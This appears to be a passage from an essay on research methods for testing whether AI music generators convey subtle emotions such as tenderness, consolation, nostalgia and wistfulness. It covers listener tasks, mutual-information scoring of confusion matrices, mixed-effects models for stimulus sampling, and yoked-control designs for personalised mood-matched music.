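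Xu encountered a related problem when two phones running MeloTune shared their listeners' moods. One phone sent a mood, the other changed its music to suit, and the app inferred from the new music that the second listener's mood had changed. The second phone then sent that mood back, and the first changed its music in turn. Xu stopped the cycle by having the app ignore, for 60 seconds, any mood inferred from music that another phone had triggered.

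The same thing could happen with one listener. If a system infers sadness partly from the songs it has just played, its own choices can lead it to keep playing sad songs. This would be worse if the listener felt too low to skip songs, because MeloTune counts a completed song as an acceptable match. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting how many songs in a row match the listener's inferred mood, then asking whether she wants more.

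## How to test for fine shades of feeling

In the listening tests published so far, researchers have mostly asked generators for feelings that differ in how pleasant or activated they are. To test whether a generator can convey tender regret as distinct from plain sadness, they would have to request feelings that hardly differ in either respect. Most of the methods they would need already exist in research on human-made music, perception and brain signals.

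### Choosing the feelings

Human-composed music can evoke different kinds of sadness. Warrenburg (2019) argues in *Subtle Semblances of Sorrow* that earlier researchers treated melancholy and grief as one emotion. In *People Experience Different Emotions from Melancholic and Grieving Music*, Warrenburg (2020) had listeners choose what they felt from a list of 24 emotions, and in a second study asked for descriptions in their own words. Melancholic passages made people feel reflective, nostalgic or calm and reminded them of rain. Listeners associated grieving passages with tension, crying, death and film-like drama. But the grieving passages may also have been more arousing, so arousal alone could explain some of the difference.

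A harder test would use tenderness, consolation, nostalgia and wistfulness, which are all gentle and fairly low in arousal. They also form two close pairs. Tenderness and consolation both involve warmth towards someone, while nostalgia and wistfulness both involve something out of reach.

People use these words differently, so each feeling also needs a short situation:

| Feeling | Situation |
|---|---|
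| Tenderness | A father looks in on his sleeping daughter the night before she starts school. |
| Consolation | After a funeral, a friend sits down beside a widow and takes her hand. |
| Nostalgia | A man finds a photograph of the lake where he spent his childhood summers. |
| Wistfulness | A woman walks past the music school she once hoped to attend. |

Before anyone writes music, a separate group should rate the valence and arousal of each situation, so that researchers can replace any that stand out. Researchers should also collect these ratings for the finished pieces. If all the consolation pieces are slower and calmer than the tender ones, listeners could succeed by noticing only that difference. Researchers would then need to test whether listeners still succeed with pieces that are similar in tempo, loudness, valence and arousal.

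Listeners might match a piece to the scenery in a situation rather than to the feeling. A composer who reads about a lake might write rippling piano figures, which listeners could connect to the lake without hearing any nostalgia. Researchers can prevent this by writing several situations for each feeling, then giving some to the composers and generators and different ones to the listeners. If listeners match the lake piece to a woman smelling her grandfather's pipe tobacco, they can't be relying on the scenery.

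Listeners also differ in emotional granularity, which Warrenburg's dissertation describes as how specifically a person labels emotional states. They should therefore sort the written situations into the four feelings before they hear any music, because someone who can't distinguish nostalgia from wistfulness in writing is unlikely to do so in a piano piece.

### Giving composers and generators the same brief

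For *Emotional Communication in Speech and Music*, four violinists and four singers composed melodies of up to nine notes to convey anger, fear, happiness, sadness or tenderness, or to sound neutral. They performed their melodies expressively, and the researchers also made "deadpan" versions with a synthesiser. A test of music generators could make a similar comparison by playing listeners each piece in its finished form and as plain piano notes. If listeners recognise consolation, for example, only in the finished version, the performance or the sound must be conveying it.

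The pieces should last a minute or two. People can recognise some emotions in less than a second of music, but *Expressing emotions through music* (Putkinen, Rassouli and Nummenmaa, 2026) says that musical emotion usually unfolds over seconds to minutes, partly through expectation and repetition. A minute or two also gives a melody time to return in a changed form, which is one way to suggest looking back.

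He and Sun recommend matching AI and human music for volume, mixing, style, familiarity and production quality. One way is to have the same engineer finish all the pieces without knowing who made them. Wu and Holmes matched their pieces more strictly, with AIVA using the same tempo and key as each human piece and all eight pieces having a piano sound. That removes many unfair differences, but it also removes variation in timbre and much of the expressive timing, which may carry the fine shades of feeling.

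An equal right to revise is harder to define. In a working day, a composer might finish three drafts while someone using a generator produces several hundred, so equal time favours the generator and an equal number of drafts favours the composer. Researchers could therefore report separate results for each generator's first output and for the best of a stated number of outputs, chosen by someone who won't be a listener in the test. Composers should also be free to choose among their drafts and revise them.

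### Three tasks for listeners

In a **matching task**, a listener hears a piece and chooses which of four situations it fits best. She doesn't have to name a feeling, but she does have to understand the situations, and people from different cultures may understand them differently. Wu and Holmes cite research in which listeners struggled to match stories from other cultures to the music that had inspired those stories.

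In a **paired-choice task**, the listener reads one situation, hears two pieces and decides which fits better. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) describes similar comparisons, but listeners usually have to say which piece is human-made or which is better. Asking about fit tests feeling instead. Listeners also don't have to name the feeling, so someone who would answer "nostalgia" to everything can't distort the results. Researchers can start with an easy pair, such as a tender piece and an angry one, and move to pairs closer in feeling until listeners do no better than guessing. The closest pair they can still tell apart shows how fine the generator's distinctions are.

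Some feelings depend on order, as when relief gives way to regret. Listeners can track these through **continuous rating**, moving a slider as the music plays. To avoid relying on a word like "regret", the slider can show how well the music fits a situation at each moment. Half the briefs could ask for relief followed by regret, and the other half for the reverse. A generator that produces mildly sad music throughout would get similar rating curves for both orders.

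All three tasks measure expressed emotion. To learn whether listeners feel consoled, researchers would have to ask a separate question, preferably to different people, because someone who has just matched a piece to a funeral may report what she thinks she should feel.

### Scoring the mistakes

Suppose listeners do the matching task with pieces from two generators. Each of the four feelings is the target equally often, and listeners answer correctly 60% of the time for both generators. The table shows their answers for pieces meant to convey tenderness.

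| | Tenderness | Consolation | Nostalgia | Wistfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Generator B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A confusion matrix is a full table of targets against answers. The other rows here follow the same pattern, so generator A's errors are spread evenly, while generator B's always fall on the other feeling in the pair.

Accuracy is the same for both because it treats all mistakes alike. Mutual information also takes account of where the mistakes fall. It measures how much an answer reveals about the target, in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so identifying one of four feelings perfectly takes two bits. The formula is:

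*I* = Σ *p*(*s*, *r*) × log₂[*p*(*s*, *r*) / (*p*(*s*) × *p*(*r*))]

Here *p*(*s*) is how often a feeling is the target, *p*(*r*) is how often listeners give an answer, and *p*(*s*, *r*) is how often the two occur together. If listeners were guessing, each combination of target and answer would occur in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the trials. Each correct combination actually occurs in 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 of them, which is 2.4 times as often. For generator A, each kind of error occurs 0.533 times as often as under guessing (0.0333 / 0.0625). For generator B, the only kind of error for each target occurs 1.6 times as often (0.1 / 0.0625). Adding up the combinations gives:

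Generator A: 0.6 × log₂(2.4) + 0.4 × log₂(0.533) = 0.758 − 0.363 ≈ 0.40 bits

Generator B: 0.6 × log₂(2.4) + 0.4 × log₂(1.6) = 0.758 + 0.271 ≈ 1.03 bits

An answer about generator B's music gives more than twice as much information as one about generator A's, because it always rules out two of the four feelings. *Musicianship Modulates Cortical Effects of Attention on Processing Musical Triads* (2024) used the same measure for listeners identifying chords, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. On that scale, generator A conveys 20% of the maximum information and generator B 51%.

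However, the higher total doesn't mean that generator B is better at fine shades. The total can be divided into information about which pair the target belongs to and information about which member of the pair it is:

| | Which pair | Which member of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.16 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Generator B | 1.00 bits | 0.03 bits | 1.03 bits |

Listeners always choose the right pair of feelings for generator B's music, but they then choose the right member of the pair little more often than chance. When they choose the right pair for generator A's music, they choose the right member 82% of the time. Someone who wants consolation rather than tenderness should therefore prefer generator A, despite its lower total score. Because of this difference, researchers should decide on the pairs before collecting data and report both how often listeners choose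 the right pair and how often they then choose the right member.

Small samples make information scores too high. As *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains, the measure can't fall below zero, so random noise produces a positive score even when the true value is zero. With 100 answers from people who were guessing, the score would average about 0.065 bits, enough to hide generator B's 0.03. A common correction is to shuffle the answers among the targets, recalculate the score and subtract the result from the original score. *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals* used the average of five shuffles. Shuffling takes little computing time, so a listening test could use a thousand.

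### Why the pieces are a sample too

Adding listeners can't make up for having too few pieces, as the comparison of Suno with Myndstream's producer showed. Researchers who treat a handful of pieces as if they were all the music of interest commit the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The remedy is a mixed-effects model like the one Stammer and colleagues used, which includes random effects for listeners and pieces, treating both as samples from larger populations. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, analysing the data once by listener and once by piece is not an adequate substitute, because it still produces too many false positives. Averaging over stimuli first doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes effects look larger than they are for individual ratings, as *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (2025) points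 out.

Wu and Holmes's study shows how much the number of pieces matters. They collected about 2,400 ratings of how engaging the imagined stories were, but their test of whether the true composer mattered had only six degrees of freedom, a measure of the independent evidence available. They had eight pieces, and lost two degrees of freedom by estimating two averages from them.

Suppose the recognition rates of pieces from one source typically vary by 15 percentage points. With four pieces per source, the difference between two sources would have an uncertainty of √(2 × 15²/4), or 10.6 points, no matter how many people listened. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, researchers would need about 36 pieces per source, or nine for each feeling. Comparing one generator with human composers would therefore take 72 pieces. This is feasible, since Juslin and colleagues used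 72 in their study of 12 genres, but they report that earlier studies of music and emotion used a median of 10. The human pieces should also come from about a dozen composers, because 36 pieces by one person would mostly measure that person's ability.

A model can also suggest that pieces don't differ when they probably do. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (August 2026) had people rate 18 pieces made by AI, by humans or by both. When the researchers added a random effect for pieces, its estimated variance was zero, so the results didn't change. But 18 pieces are few for estimating it. The model also included listeners' guesses about who had made each piece, and if people attributed the weaker pieces to AI, those guesses may have accounted for some of the differences in quality.

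### Human music as the benchmark

Juslin (2013), in *What does music express?*, distinguishes three standards for musical expression. One accepts whatever a single listener hears, which nobody can prove wrong, and another requires listeners to agree with one another. The strictest, accuracy, requires them to hear what the musician intended. In a test of generators, the brief replaces the musician's intention.

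Researchers should report agreement among listeners as well as accuracy, because listeners can agree on an emotion the brief didn't ask for. If most listeners match a piece to nostalgia when the brief asked for consolation, the piece is expressive but the generator didn't follow the brief. If their answers are scattered, the music is probably vague. A better text encoder might solve the first problem but not the second.

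Human composers won't get perfect scores either. Juslin reports that listeners often agree well on the broad emotional character of music, less well on nuances, and poorly on labels such as jealousy, pity and devotion. According to Putkinen and colleagues, people also recognise peace and longing less reliably across cultures than happiness, sadness or fear. So AI music has to be compared with human pieces written to the same briefs and heard by the same listeners.

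Suppose the composers' pieces convey 0.30 bits about which member of a pair they were written for. If a generator's pieces conveyed 0.29 bits, that would be good evidence that it matched the composers' fine expressiveness, provided the margin of error ruled out a serious shortfall, such as anything below 0.24. Researchers would have to set that limit in advance, because failing to find a difference in a small study doesn't show that two sources are equal. If the generator's pieces conveyed as much as the composers' about which pair they were written for, but only 0.03 bits about which member, that would be strong evidence that the generator lacked the composers' fine expressiveness. If the composers also scored close to zero on which member, the distinction might be too fine for wordless music of that length, and the result wouldn't be evidence of a weakness particular to AI.

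### Crossing the true source with the label

The main test should have no source labels, but a second experiment could show whether listeners' beliefs about who made the music interfere with fine distinctions. Researchers could use Wu and Holmes's crossed design, in which every combination of true source and label appeared once in each half of the trials. This stops tiredness from affecting one combination more than another. Wu and Holmes also didn't ask whether the music was familiar, because the question might have hinted that some pieces labelled as AI were really by known composers.

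If accuracy falls whenever the label is "AI", including for human pieces, listeners may be paying less attention or looking for less meaning. The label would then be making the listening experience worse, but the result wouldn't be evidence against the generator's sound. If accuracy is lower for AI pieces under both labels, the weakness is in the music. Wu and Holmes warn that detailed stories about how a piece was made, though they might seem more realistic than a bare label, can be unconvincing when the details don't fit what listeners hear.

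### Music made for somebody else

Testing state matching requires a different comparison. Suppose the woman who resigned describes her evening to a system, hears the piece it generates and feels understood. She might have felt the same after any attractive piano piece she believed was for her. A **yoked control** tests this by giving some listeners music made for their own state and others music the system made for another person's. Both groups hear the same kind of music, of the same quality and novelty, and expect the same benefit.

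Researchers use this design in neurofeedback, in which people try to change a signal taken from their own brain activity. *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative* calls it the gold standard for showing that individual feedback matters. The plan for a trial in *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults* (2025) gives control participants a recording of somebody else's feedback, so both groups appear to succeed equally often. Apparent success can motivate people and strengthen a placebo effect. In *A randomised controlled trial of amygdala fMRI-neurofeedback versus sham-feedback in borderline-personality disorder* (2025), neither the participants nor the investigator know who gets which feedback. Musical studies have been less careful. *Music in the loop* (2025) reviewed 15 neurofeedback studies that used music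 and found that only six had any control group or condition. The comparisons in those six included random feedback, no feedback and usual practice.

The choice of partner determines how fine a match the test can detect. If the woman's partner was elated, her own piece could win just by being quieter. A better partner would be a man who likes the job he moved abroad for but misses his family, because his feelings are also mixed and subdued. The neurofeedback study of narratives proposes a similar control, with a partner from the same condition who had interpreted the story in the same way. Both pieces should use the same instruments. Otherwise, if the woman asks for a piano and hears a cello, she will know that the piece is her partner's.

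Some partners will happen to feel the same, and then the control piece will suit the listener as well as her own does. *Activity or connectivity?*, a neurofeedback study in Huntington's disease, checked for this by correlating the brain signals of control participants with those of their partners, and found very low correlations. A music study could ask independent readers how similar the two people's descriptions are. If fitting the music to the person works, its advantage should be larger when the descriptions differ more.

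Each person could use the system on 20 evenings, hearing music generated for her on ten and a stored piece from an earlier user on the other ten, in random order. A single evening would not be enough, and playing both pieces in a row would not work well because the first would change the mood that the second is supposed to fit. Before listening, she would say whether she wanted the music to match her mood or help her out of it, and afterwards she would rate how well it had done that. If one person's ratings typically vary by 1.5 points from evening to evening, the average difference between the two kinds of music for 50 people would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, assuming that everyone benefits to a similar degree.

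If listeners did clearly better with music made for them than with music made for a partner in a similar state, that would be evidence that the system matches fine shades of feeling. If they did better only when the partner's state was very different, that would show only that the system detects broad moods. If they did equally well with their own music and a partner's, fitting the music to each listener would have added nothing, even if everyone felt better.

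### Weeks of listening

Resonance takes longer to test. To see whether attachment develops, He and Sun call for studies in which people hear AI music repeatedly. But a piece may come to matter because of the evening on which someone first heard it. Researchers can deal with this by assigning the music at random, which would spread important evenings evenly across three kinds of music. On an evening that matters to her, a participant would receive a piece generated for her, a piece generated for a similar stranger, or a piece written by a human to the same brief as the first.

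Familiarity is another difficulty, since people often come to like what they hear repeatedly. For the first two weeks, everyone should hear the assigned piece equally often. For the next ten weeks, they could play it as much or as little as they liked.

Researchers could occasionally ask participants a short question about why they had played their piece, because play counts alone wouldn't be enough. A piece might get 50 plays just by being on a playlist for falling asleep. After three months, researchers could play the opening and ask participants what came to mind, whether the piece seemed to understand something about them, and whether they would mind losing it. The analysis should include people who dropped out where possible, because those who felt nothing for their piece are the most likely to leave.

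If people returned to their own generated pieces about as often as to the human ones, for similar reasons, and associated as many memories with them, that would be good evidence that generated music can resonate. If the stranger's pieces did as well, resonance would not depend on fitting the music to the listener's exact feeling. If people liked the generated pieces at first but had forgotten them by the third month, while still returning to the human ones, immediate ratings would have missed the difference.
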